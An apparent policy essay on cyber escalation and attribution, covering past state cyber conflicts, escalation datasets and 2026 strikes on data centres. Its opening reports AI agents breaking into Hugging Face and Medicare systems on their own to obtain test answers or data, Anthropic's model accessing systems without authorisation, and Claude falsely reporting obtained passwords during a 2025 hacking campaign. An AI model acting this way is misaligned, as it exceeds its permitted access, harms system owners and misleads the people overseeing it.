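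OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker when it announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get the solutions to a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that, even then, the two companies described the route into the systems differently. Those were early accounts from companies that were cooperating, and two hostile governments would have had less reason to share their findings.

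If the models had broken into a Chinese state laboratory instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company with government customers. If Beijing had complained on 17 July, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. When the truth came out four days later, the denial would have looked like a lie. The explanation that the models had acted on their own would have looked like a cover story, because a state caught spying might say the same thing. Governments have often asked each other to believe that a hacker acted without orders, and they now also have to consider that an AI agent may have carried out an attack without any person directing it.

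On 30 July, Anthropic also reported three incidents of unauthorised access by its own model, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore.

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the Australian government's public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI confirmed this in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email and draws on nearly 100 pages of correspondence that a minister released to parliament.

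The agent had first failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

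The intrusion did little harm, but there were long delays in reporting it. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs of its agents. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

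Australia responded with a task force and a review, and the affair strengthened the case for an AI safety law. But Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI had volunteered the information. If a rival government had discovered the same intrusion into its server without being told, it would have seen an American company's system reading the server's settings and testing whether it could write files there. A human hacker preparing to sabotage the server would do the same, so the government could have mistaken the intrusion for the start of an attack. The risk of such a misunderstanding is part of the case for a US–China channel for AI incidents.

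### Whether AI also speeds up attribution

AI has made some investigative work faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen login details and separate real damage from decoys. It said this took hours instead of the usual days. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic used Claude extensively in its investigation and spent ten days mapping the campaign.

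Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models that refused were Anthropic's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The operator of an American data centre might hesitate to use a Chinese model while investigating a suspected Chinese attack, and would be better off arranging access to a suitable model in advance.

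Most of the time saved was in working out what the intruder had done. AI should also help to compare code and servers across thousands of old cases, as Matonis did by hand, and might have spotted the mismatch in Olympic Destroyer within minutes. But a forger could use the same tools to find and correct such mismatches before releasing a program. No published study settles which side gains more.

AI can also make its own mistakes. During the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes reported to the hackers that it had obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secrets it had found. A forensic agent with the same fault might report a false link between two attacks. People would have to check its findings, which would use up some of the time saved.

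Log analysis, however fast, cannot show who ordered an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed account of the attack within days but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI searched its own systems. The best evidence about an attack by an AI agent may be in the records of the company that runs the model. If that company is in the suspected country, the victim has to rely on it for evidence and may not believe it in a crisis.

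## The record of past cyber conflicts

In the public record, which goes back to about 2007, governments that decided who was behind a cyberattack on them have mostly responded with restraint. They have complained, imposed sanctions, brought criminal charges and hacked back, but they have hardly ever used force.

### Attacks that victims answered without force

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn, which angered Russia and many Russian speakers in Estonia. Over the next three weeks, attackers flooded the websites of parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers with so much traffic that many stopped working. Estonian ministers blamed the Kremlin, which denied involvement and declined to help the investigation. An Estonian court fined one student about $1,600. NATO set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the following year, but this was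 only partly a response to the attacks, because Estonia had proposed the centre in 2003.

Stuxnet did more damage, wrecking roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Press reports traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. In August 2012, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran erased the data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. From September, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, the Aramco hackers had already spent months inside the company's network, whereas the attacks on the banks needed no such preparation and did little harm. The United States charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks in 2016.

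The hackers who attacked Aramco hit a country that had no known part in Stuxnet, which looks like the start of a spiral. But nobody broke any more machinery, and Aramco kept pumping oil throughout. It is also unclear how far Iran was avenging Stuxnet, because by 2012 it faced new sanctions on its oil exports, and a few months before the Aramco attack somebody had wiped computers at its oil ministry.

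In November 2014 North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. They leaked employees' emails and wiped thousands of computers. After they threatened cinemas, Sony called off the planned release. President Obama described the attack as vandalism rather than an act of war and promised a proportional response. A few days later North Korea's internet failed for several hours, but the United States has never said whether it was responsible. In January 2015 it imposed sanctions on ten people and three organisations.

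In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off electricity. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. An investigation quoted in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their patient reconnaissance rather than their tools or expertise. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, using code that was written for Ukraine's grid equipment and automated much of the work.

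Ukraine blamed Russia for both blackouts but took no public action that looked like retaliation. It was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, and a few hours without power hardly changed its reasons for fighting. The 2020 American indictment over NotPetya also covered both blackouts.

Albania reacted more sharply after Iranian hackers wiped government computers and shut down many online public services in July 2022. Albania shelters members of the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, which was about to hold a conference in the country. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, Albania considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. In September it instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. Within days,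 hackers disrupted the computer system at Albania's borders, but the dispute did not turn violent.

### When hacking replaced force, and force answered hacking

In June 2019, the United States responded to Iran's shooting down of an American drone worth more than $100 million with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. According to press reports, Cyber Command disabled computers that controlled Iranian missile launches and wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

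Iran did not respond to the hack with violence, but the calm did not last. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants, and the United States blamed Iran. In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases that housed American troops. These attacks were not retaliation for the hack, but the hack had done nothing to resolve the conflict between the two countries.

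In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen give another example of hacking as a substitute for force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of traffic temporarily overwhelmed the websites of Turkish state banks and government departments. They argue that this was much better than Russian missiles landing on Turkish bases. That is true, but the example shows substitution only if Moscow ordered the attack and would otherwise have considered using missiles.

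In May 2019, during a weekend of heavy rocket fire from Gaza, the Israeli army announced that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas and had then bombed the building where the hackers worked. The strike is often cited as the first time a state bombed hackers in immediate response to a cyberattack.

Israel's strike on Hamas's hackers is weaker evidence of escalation than it sounds, however. Israel hit some 300 other targets that weekend, so the conflict had already moved beyond cyberattacks, and Hamas could not retaliate on anything like the scale that a major power could. The American drone strike that killed a hacker working for Islamic State in Syria in 2015 also took place during an armed conflict, when hackers are military targets like any others.

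Comparing a wiped computer with an expelled diplomat takes some judgement, but only Israel's response was plainly more violent than what provoked it:

| Provocation | Response compared with the provocation | Did the response use physical force? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Estonian websites, 2007 | Smaller | No |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Less physical damage, but to more countries | No |
| Attacks on American banks, 2012 | Smaller | No |
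| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Smaller, or about equal if the United States cut off North Korea's internet | No |
| Ukrainian power cuts, 2015 and 2016 | Smaller | No, though the two sides were already fighting |
| Iran's shooting down of an American drone, 2019 | Smaller | No, a hack replaced an air strike |
| Hamas's attempted cyberattack, 2019 | Greater | Yes |
| Attack on Albania's government, 2022 | Arguably greater, but only in diplomatic terms | No |

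### Counting the incidents

People remember these cases because they were unusual, so the cases may give a distorted picture of how states normally behave. Valeriano and Ryan Maness have tried to correct for this by listing every publicly known cyber operation between rival states. They published the first version of their Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset in 2014. Version 2.0, the latest release, covers 2000 to 2020.

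"Dyadic" means that the researchers study pairs of states, and they include only pairs with a continuing rivalry. They leave out criminals and other attackers without links to a state. Each entry covers a whole operation, which may involve many break-ins, and is based on a news article and a technical report. Several people collected and checked the data. The more than 20 variables include the attacker's aim and the severity of the harm, scored from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death.

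*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) lists 429 incidents, while the Modern War Institute gives the total as 433. About 61% were espionage and 28% were simple disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic. Only 10.7% were "degradation", meaning attempts to damage or destroy the target's systems. None scored above 6 for severity, and few scored 5 or 6. The number at level 4 has more than doubled since the previous version, to 115, partly because the dataset grew by more than half.

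For the question of escalation, the most useful figures come from the previous version, which Valeriano and Jensen analysed in their Cato Institute paper. They looked at 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 and checked whether the victim hacked back within a year:

| What the victim did within a year | Number of operations |
|---|---|
| No known cyber response | 183 |
| Low-level cyber response, such as defacing a website | 54 |
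| More serious cyber response | 35 |

Of the 35 more serious responses, 25 were American counterattacks on Russian or Chinese hackers. Responses tended to match the severity of the original attack and were rarely harsher. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations found the same pattern in an earlier, smaller version of the data. In that version, 78% of incidents drew no response, 15% drew a cyber response, and 6% drew a "conventional" response. The cyber response was more severe than the original attack in only two cases.

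Attackers seldom gained much. In version 2.0 of the dataset, 2.8% of operations won any political concession, down from 4.5% in the previous version. A victim that expects to recover within days has little reason to make concessions and probably little reason to fight.

Other researchers count more broadly. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents lists about 2,250 politically motivated incidents from January 2020 to April 2025, because it includes attackers who do not work for a state. In *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, Entrikin and Lucyshyn describe a collection that held 16,382 events by February 2026, including attacks for money. Adding incidents such as ransom demands makes escalation look rarer without showing how governments respond to rival governments. The narrower Valeriano and Maness data are more useful for studying those responses, though American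 agencies helped to collect them and the team acknowledges that it cannot fully remove the resulting bias.

### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

Hacking might affect a war in smaller ways that a list of incidents would miss. It could provoke more violence or reduce it by disrupting the enemy's plans. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested this with daily data from eastern Ukraine. They counted 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 acts of violence using press reports, hackers' announcements and records of unusual internet traffic, keeping only events that more than one source had reported.

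Their main analysis covers the heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015. They had daily counts of violence by government forces, violence by the rebels, hacking by supporters of Ukraine, and hacking by supporters of the rebels. Their model predicts each count from the recent values of all four, while allowing for elections, holidays and ceasefires. A burst of cyberattacks should help predict more fighting over the following days if hacking provoked violence, and less if it held the enemy back.

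The model easily detected retaliation on the battlefield. After a surge in rebel attacks, government violence rose and peaked about two days later, while the rebels responded to government attacks immediately. Over 30 days, government attacks accounted for 12% of the variation in rebel violence, and rebel attacks for 7% of the variation in government violence. Hacking by either side never accounted for more than 2% of the variation in violence, and the hackers did not respond to each other.

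Kostyuk and Zhukov also interviewed 14 hackers and security experts to find out why. One explanation was poor coordination. Volunteers calling themselves the Ukrainian Cyber Forces carried out three-quarters of the attacks in the data. Their leader said he had repeatedly given intelligence from hacked security cameras to Ukraine's security service, but it would not work with him. Others suggested that Russia may not have tried very hard, because it was already spying through Ukraine's networks and did not want to lose that access. This is the "use it and lose it" problem that Borghard and Lonergan describe.

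The results from Syria, which covered 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016, were much the same. Kostyuk and Zhukov treat these results more cautiously because many more groups were fighting in Syria and the researchers had no interviews to help explain the numbers.

The study is good evidence that low-level hacking neither intensifies nor calms a war already under way, but much weaker evidence about how a war might start. Most of the attacks were nuisances such as flooded websites and hijacked cameras, and both blackouts happened after the period covered by the main analysis. Kostyuk and Zhukov think the pattern could differ if major powers attacked each other. They compare hacking to air power in the First World War, when armies mostly used aircraft for reconnaissance, and point out that bombing was devastating 25 years later.

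*Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) compared cyber incidents in the European repository with about 1.5 million violent events and protests around the world. The monthly totals tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was stronger for shelling, air strikes and other remote violence (0.68) than for battles (0.45), and there was none for protests (0.01). Disruptive hacking was more closely correlated with the violence than data theft was.

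But the correlation almost disappears within individual countries. It was 0.04 for Ukraine and 0.01 for Russia, where the connection should be strongest if hacking caused fighting or fighting caused hacking. Monthly totals of hacking and fighting both rose over the period, which could produce a global correlation even if the two were unrelated. Clipea acknowledges this and does not claim to have found a cause. Monthly totals could also hide a quick reaction, because they don't show whether a hack came two days before an air strike or two days after it.

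Clipea also summarises a 2024 study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, who found that countries with more internet access were more likely to be involved in cyber conflict and less likely to be involved in conventional conflict. The finding fits the idea that states hack instead of fighting. It might also reflect wealth, since rich countries have more internet access and other reasons to avoid war.

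### The attacks that governments did not make

In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from their data, wargames and surveys that "cyber operations offer a valuable escalatory offramp", meaning a way for leaders to step back from a fight. In *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2021) argues that this conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. He himself expects, as does Richard Harknett, that constant hacking will make peacetime rivalry more stable. He accepts that hacking between rivals has not led to crises or wars, but he does not think this is evidence of how hacking affects a crisis that has already begun.

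Researchers who study conventional conflict learned decades ago to distinguish disputes from crises. They had a large dataset of "militarised disputes", in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Only 62% of these disputes qualified as crises if both sides had to have done so, and only 23% if leaders also had to feel that time was short and something vital was at stake. The researchers therefore built separate datasets for crises instead of assuming that leaders behave the same way in both. According to Fischerkeller, none of the cyber disputes that Valeriano and his colleagues recorded between 2000 and 2014 would count as a crisis.

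The American hack of Iran in June 2019 came later and did happen during a crisis. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, so it had good reasons not to retaliate.

A deeper problem is that governments choose which attacks to make, and they presumably avoid those they expect to end badly. Because of this selection effect, the record consists mostly of attacks that were safe to make. Suppose that over 20 years governments have 440 opportunities to hack a rival. In 400 of them the chance of causing a war is one in 2,000, and in the other 40 it is one in five. If governments take only the 400 safe opportunities, there is an 82% chance that no war will follow. If they also took the 40 dangerous ones, they could expect about eight wars. Someone who studied only the attacks that happened would conclude that hacking rarely causes war.

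There is some direct evidence that governments screen their operations in this way. The Cato Institute paper describes a secret 2012 American directive that required officials to weigh the risks of each offensive operation and keep its effects limited and non-lethal. It also repeats the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a 2017 discussion about how to pressure North Korea. When an adviser recommended cyber operations, President Trump reportedly complained that the adviser and his cyber were "going to get me in a war".

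In August 2018, the United States relaxed its rules to give the armed forces more freedom to launch cyberattacks. Valeriano and Jensen warned that this would increase the danger of escalation. Version 2.0 of their dataset covers two more years and still contains nothing above level 6. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the earlier calm did not depend entirely on strict American rules. But two years is a short period, and commanders with more freedom may still have avoided the riskiest targets.

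Screening like this could fail in a crisis over Taiwan, because leaders who already expect war care less about the extra risk. They may then take one of the 40 opportunities they had always passed up, and 20 years of safe attacks would be weak evidence of what would follow.

Secrecy also distorts the record, and can make escalation look either more or less common than it is. A war is hard to hide, so hacks that remain secret must have ended without one. Counting them would make war look even rarer. But secrecy can hide the victim's response. If a government quietly sabotages a factory in retaliation for a hack, a researcher may record the hack as unanswered. Secrecy can also hide near misses, such as a meeting at which ministers discussed an air strike and decided against it.

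### How much a clean record can prove

Even without selection effects, the absence of a war proves less than it seems to, because few past attacks resemble the ones that cause concern. If each attack has a probability p of causing a war, and the attacks are independent of each other, the chance that n of them cause no war is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5%, a common statistical cut-off, gives the highest value of p that the record still leaves reasonably open:

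p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer depends heavily on which past attacks count as comparable:

| Past attacks that count as comparable | Number (n) | Highest plausible chance of war per attack |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents in version 2.0 of the dataset | 433 | 0.7% |
| Only degradation attacks | About 46 | 6% |
| Only the most harmful attacks, assuming there were ten | 10 | 26% |
| Serious attacks between nuclear powers in an open military crisis | 0 | No limit |

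These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk may be far lower. But people who cite the hundreds of cyberattacks that have passed without a war are using the first row, and the fear about Taiwan concerns the kind of case in the last row.

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 comes closest to an example of the last row. The two nuclear powers exchanged missile strikes over four days. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* calls it their most serious escalation in decades. Hackers on both sides joined in, but much of the visible hacking was done by politically motivated volunteers, who mostly cause a nuisance. The fighting followed a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, not a cyberattack, and ended in a ceasefire. So minor hacking need not make a nuclear crisis unmanageable, but nobody knows what would have happened if one side had shut down the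 other's power grid during the fighting.

### Whether restraint survives serious damage

People who find the record reassuring can reply that harm alone is not enough to start a war, because states have shown restraint even after very harmful attacks. Stuxnet destroyed equipment central to Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran did not respond with military force. NotPetya's victims lost billions of dollars, and their governments did not use force either.

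NotPetya is particularly good evidence because it weakens the selection argument, which is that attackers choose damage they think is safe to cause. The hackers aimed at Ukraine and probably did not intend to cripple companies all over the world, yet the victims' governments still held back.

NotPetya spread its damage over companies in many countries, and no government lost anything it considered vital to its survival. Most of those governments were not in a military crisis with Russia at the time. Destroying a large AI data centre would concentrate a lasting loss in one country and possibly in one company.

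Stuxnet is closer in this respect, since it hit a single programme that Iran's leaders valued highly. But Iran was much weaker than the countries it suspected, so its restraint does not show what the United States or China would do. Stuxnet also worked slowly. Iran's centrifuges had been failing for months before anyone discovered the code, so its leaders never faced a sudden shock that forced them to choose a response.

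The cases therefore cover serious damage in peacetime and minor damage in a crisis, but not serious damage in a crisis between two nuclear powers. States might show restraint in such a crisis too, because the factors that restrained them in the past, such as doubt about the culprit and hope of a quick recovery, would probably be weaker but would not all disappear.

Governments could also become suspicious of hacking because it has preceded past wars. In July 2008 attackers began to overwhelm Georgian websites, including the president's, nearly three weeks before Russia and Georgia went to war. Russian hackers disabled Viasat's modems about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Neither attack caused the war that followed, but hacking can help a country prepare for an attack. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) gives the example of disrupting early-warning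 radar so that forces can approach undetected. A government that suffered a serious hack during a confrontation might therefore conclude that an invasion was coming, even if hacking has rarely caused wars.

Ukraine's experience since 2022 also supports Borghard and Lonergan's worry that a state may turn to force when hacking fails. A 2023 review by Aviv and Ferri, cited by Clipea, found that 75% to 85% of the cyberattacks on Ukraine flooded systems with traffic, while only 2% to 3% used highly destructive programs. Where hacking did little harm to Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Russia launched physical attacks on data centres and telecommunications. Russia evidently regarded data centres as worth bombing, but the two countries were already at war, so it did not have to escalate from hacking to armed conflict.

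## Strikes on data centres in the wars of 2026

Russia had bombed some Ukrainian data centres by 2023, but such attacks became much more common in 2026. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck commercial data centres that year, and Ukraine said openly that it was retaliating for similar Russian attacks. The strikes help show how long the damage lasts, who else suffers and whether a victim retaliates in kind, but they reveal little about how governments respond to hacking because the attackers used drones and missiles.

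### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes structural damage, a loss of power, and water damage from fire-suppression systems.

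The outages disrupted banks and payment platforms, and some data was permanently lost. AWS divides each of its regions into physically separate "availability zones" so that a fault in one should leave the others running. On 15 September, AWS said that customers' data could not be recovered from one zone in the UAE or from any zone in Bahrain, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Engineers were still trying to recover data from two other zones in the UAE. Customers who had stored their data only in Bahrain would have lost every copy, even if they had spread the copies across zones.

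Most customers were running again by then, because they had backups in other regions or could copy data that was still accessible. But six months after the strikes, AWS was telling clients to leave its Middle East data centres and gave no date for the sites' recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A few drones had put the sites out of action for about as long as Gladstone AI predicted for a cheap attack on an AI data centre.

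The Iranian news agency Fars linked the Bahrain strike to the role it said such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, and its truth alone would not settle whether the buildings were lawful targets.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened, but not hit, a much larger site called Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi planned for OpenAI and its partners. It was originally meant to cover ten square miles. By September the project was reportedly under review, and the UAE was considering putting data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about heat applies here, since a buried site would still need a way to release its heat.

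In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the Gulf and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, neither Amazon nor its competitors can promise customers that the disruption won't happen again, and insurance for such sites has become more expensive.

A threat like this can discourage investment without another drone strike, because an attacker that has already hit three data centres is easy to believe. It is hard to say how much the threats contributed to the UAE's second thoughts, since the damage to Amazon's sites would have worried investors anyway.

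### Hacking in the Iran war

The two sides also hacked each other during the war. American commanders said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors as the campaign began. In March, a group called Handala, which American officials link to Iranian intelligence, wiped devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Handala said the attack was retaliation for strikes on Iran. American authorities responded by seizing websites the group used.

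The opening American cyber operations helped the bombers rather than replacing them, so they resemble Russia's attack on Viasat more than President Trump's decision in 2019 to hack Iran instead of bombing it.

The attack on Stryker is harder to classify. Hacking let Iran's supporters hurt a company inside the United States, which Iranian missiles could not reach. The attack might have relieved some pressure to retaliate in other ways, but Iran was also firing missiles and drones at targets in the region. The American response was mild, but that means less because the United States was already bombing Iran. As in Kostyuk and Zhukov's study of eastern Ukraine, any effect of the hacking on the level of violence would have been small compared with the fighting itself.

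### How Russia and Ukraine reached data centres

Russia and Ukraine had been attacking each other's economies long before they turned to data centres. Russia bombed Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine sent drones against Russian oil refineries. On 18 July 2026, Ukraine also began hitting warehouses belonging to Wildberries, a large Russian online retailer. Meduza's *Ozon was the big winner from Wildberries ruin* (2026) reports that journalists and analysts counted 23 damaged or destroyed warehouses and at least 14 deaths. Five weeks later Ukraine turned to the warehouses of Ozon, a competitor. Ukraine's defence ministry called such attacks "long-range sanctions".

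Russia started its campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September. An attack on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Over the next two weeks, Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies and attacked some of them more than once.

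Russia's defence ministry said the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reports that the ministry also called the strikes "a forced digital detox". That joke fits badly with the claim that the targets were military, since ordinary people would notice being offline.

Ukraine answered on 8 October with a strike on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, taxis, payments and cloud services. The main events were:

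| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Digital infrastructure in the Kyiv region | About 100,000 households lose fixed-line internet |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | The site shuts down completely |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules stop working |
| 11 October | Yandex, near Vladimir | The site shuts down completely |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Drones hit a data centre that was still under construction |
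| 18 October | A site serving the social network VKontakte, St Petersburg | The company says little about the damage |
| 2 December | A data centre in Ukraine | Russia's defence ministry announces a strike |

Ukraine's intended target at Sasovo was unclear at first. The data centre occupies part of the former premises of a machine-tool plant that serves the defence industry and is under Western sanctions. On the day of the strike, Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that either the data centre or the plant could have been the target. If Kyiv had kept quiet, Russian officials might have taken the strike for another attack on an arms supplier.

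President Volodymyr Zelensky removed most of the doubt the same evening. "We always respond in kind," he told journalists (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). After the Kaluga strike he spoke of a "mirror response" (24 Канал, 2026, *Зеркальный ответ*). He told Moscow what the strikes were for by naming the offence he was answering, but he did not say that they would stop if Russia stopped.

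### Why three strikes caused so much disruption

Yandex had prepared for a smaller disaster. It regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five. If the six were the same size and normally ran at 75% of capacity, losing one would push the others to 90%, which they could manage. Losing three would push the remaining three to 150%. To withstand that, Yandex would have had to leave half its capacity idle in normal times.

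The Kaluga site kept running in part, so the real shortfall was smaller. But after the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, and an analyst quoted by Meduza concluded that it had run out of spare capacity. The company advised customers to rent servers from competitors, including VK Cloud. A week later, drones hit the site serving VKontakte, which has the same parent company as VK Cloud.

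Many Russians could not order a taxi, read their email or pay for things. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a user of Yandex's payment service who could not buy food because all their money was in a frozen account. The disruption also affected news sites, an airport in St Petersburg, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings.

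The effects spread to other countries. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. Engineers would expect this kind of spillover from an attack on a general cloud site. None of those governments appears to have treated it as a reason to retaliate, but their restraint over a few days without a taxi app is weak evidence of how they would respond to a more serious disruption.

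Russia made the damage worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, where Ukrainian drones can reach it. Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit what it lost to Russian attacks, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Many governments want AI infrastructure at home so that no foreign power can switch it off, but keeping everything there can put every copy within range of the same weapons in a war.

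### How much lasting damage Ukraine did

By 11 November Yandex had restored most of its services, although the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. The sites Ukraine hit in October had held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

Yandex recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and said the remaining 2.84% was lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the lost data could be about 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, and on 11 October it changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

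The harm to Russian AI is harder to measure. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models, and the third was at Vladimir. Yandex had moved all three to a new location by late October, which suggests that at least part of them survived. The supercomputers use A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and Russia would struggle to replace any that Ukraine destroyed.

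Russia was far behind in the AI race before the strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years, and concludes that the strikes will hardly affect the global race. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the campaign group Internet Protection Society, said, however, that the strikes had put Russia far behind.

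The sites were also small by American standards. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, put the design capacity of Kaluga, Yandex's largest data centre, at 63 megawatts (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). New Carlisle has about 16 times that capacity. A similar attack there would destroy equipment worth far more, but a handful of drones might damage a much smaller share of the campus.

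### Whether the retaliation was really in kind

Ukraine's claim that it retaliated in kind is plausible. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) describes the Sasovo attack as the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022. Ukraine had been hitting distant refineries and warehouses for months, so it could probably have attacked a data centre earlier, but it did so about two weeks after Russia began its own campaign.

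Another explanation is that Ukraine was already attacking the businesses on which the Russian economy depends, and might have hit data centres next whatever Russia did. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the Yandex strikes as a new phase of that campaign. Both explanations could be true. Russia's attacks may have affected when Ukraine hit data centres and how it justified the strikes more than whether it hit them at all.

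Ukraine struck the same type of target as Russia had, but the effects differed. Russia's best-documented attack cut off 100,000 households. Ukraine kept up its strikes for ten days and disrupted services that millions of people used in several countries. The two are difficult to compare exactly, and Russia had hit more companies. In earlier recorded cyber conflicts, victims seldom responded more harshly than they had been attacked, but Ukraine's response seems to have caused more disruption than Russia's original strikes. This was partly because Russia had concentrated so many services in so few buildings, which Ukraine may not have fully anticipated.

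Retaliating in kind may also have limited the violence. Russian strikes killed more than 50 people in Pryluky and Kramatorsk around the time of the Sasovo attack, which injured nobody. Zelensky promised a response to those deaths too, but said that Ukraine would never retaliate against children. He treated attacks on civilians as a separate offence from attacks on data centres, requiring a different response.

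Russia kept attacking data centres after the retaliation. On 2 December, nearly eight weeks after Sasovo, Russia's defence ministry announced that its forces had hit another Ukrainian data centre overnight, along with logistics centres and a gas distribution hub, as Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026) reports. The retaliation may still have had some deterrent effect, since Russia might have hit more data centres without it. But the continued attacks suggest that one round of matching strikes is unlikely to end them.

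### Would the United States and China behave the same way?

Armies now bomb data centres. Iran, Russia and Ukraine, which have very different governments and war aims, all decided within eight months that these sites were worth attacking. If fighting broke out over Taiwan, commanders on both sides would probably consider data centres as targets from the start.

The strikes do not make the prediction behind MAIM correct. None of the three attackers said it was trying to stop a rival from building dangerous AI. Russia and Iranian media pointed to military uses, while Ukraine spoke of retaliation. Kyiv may have welcomed the damage to Yandex's supercomputers, but the strikes would have made sense as economic warfare even if Yandex had never trained a model. Its data centres were attractive targets because so much of daily life depended on them.

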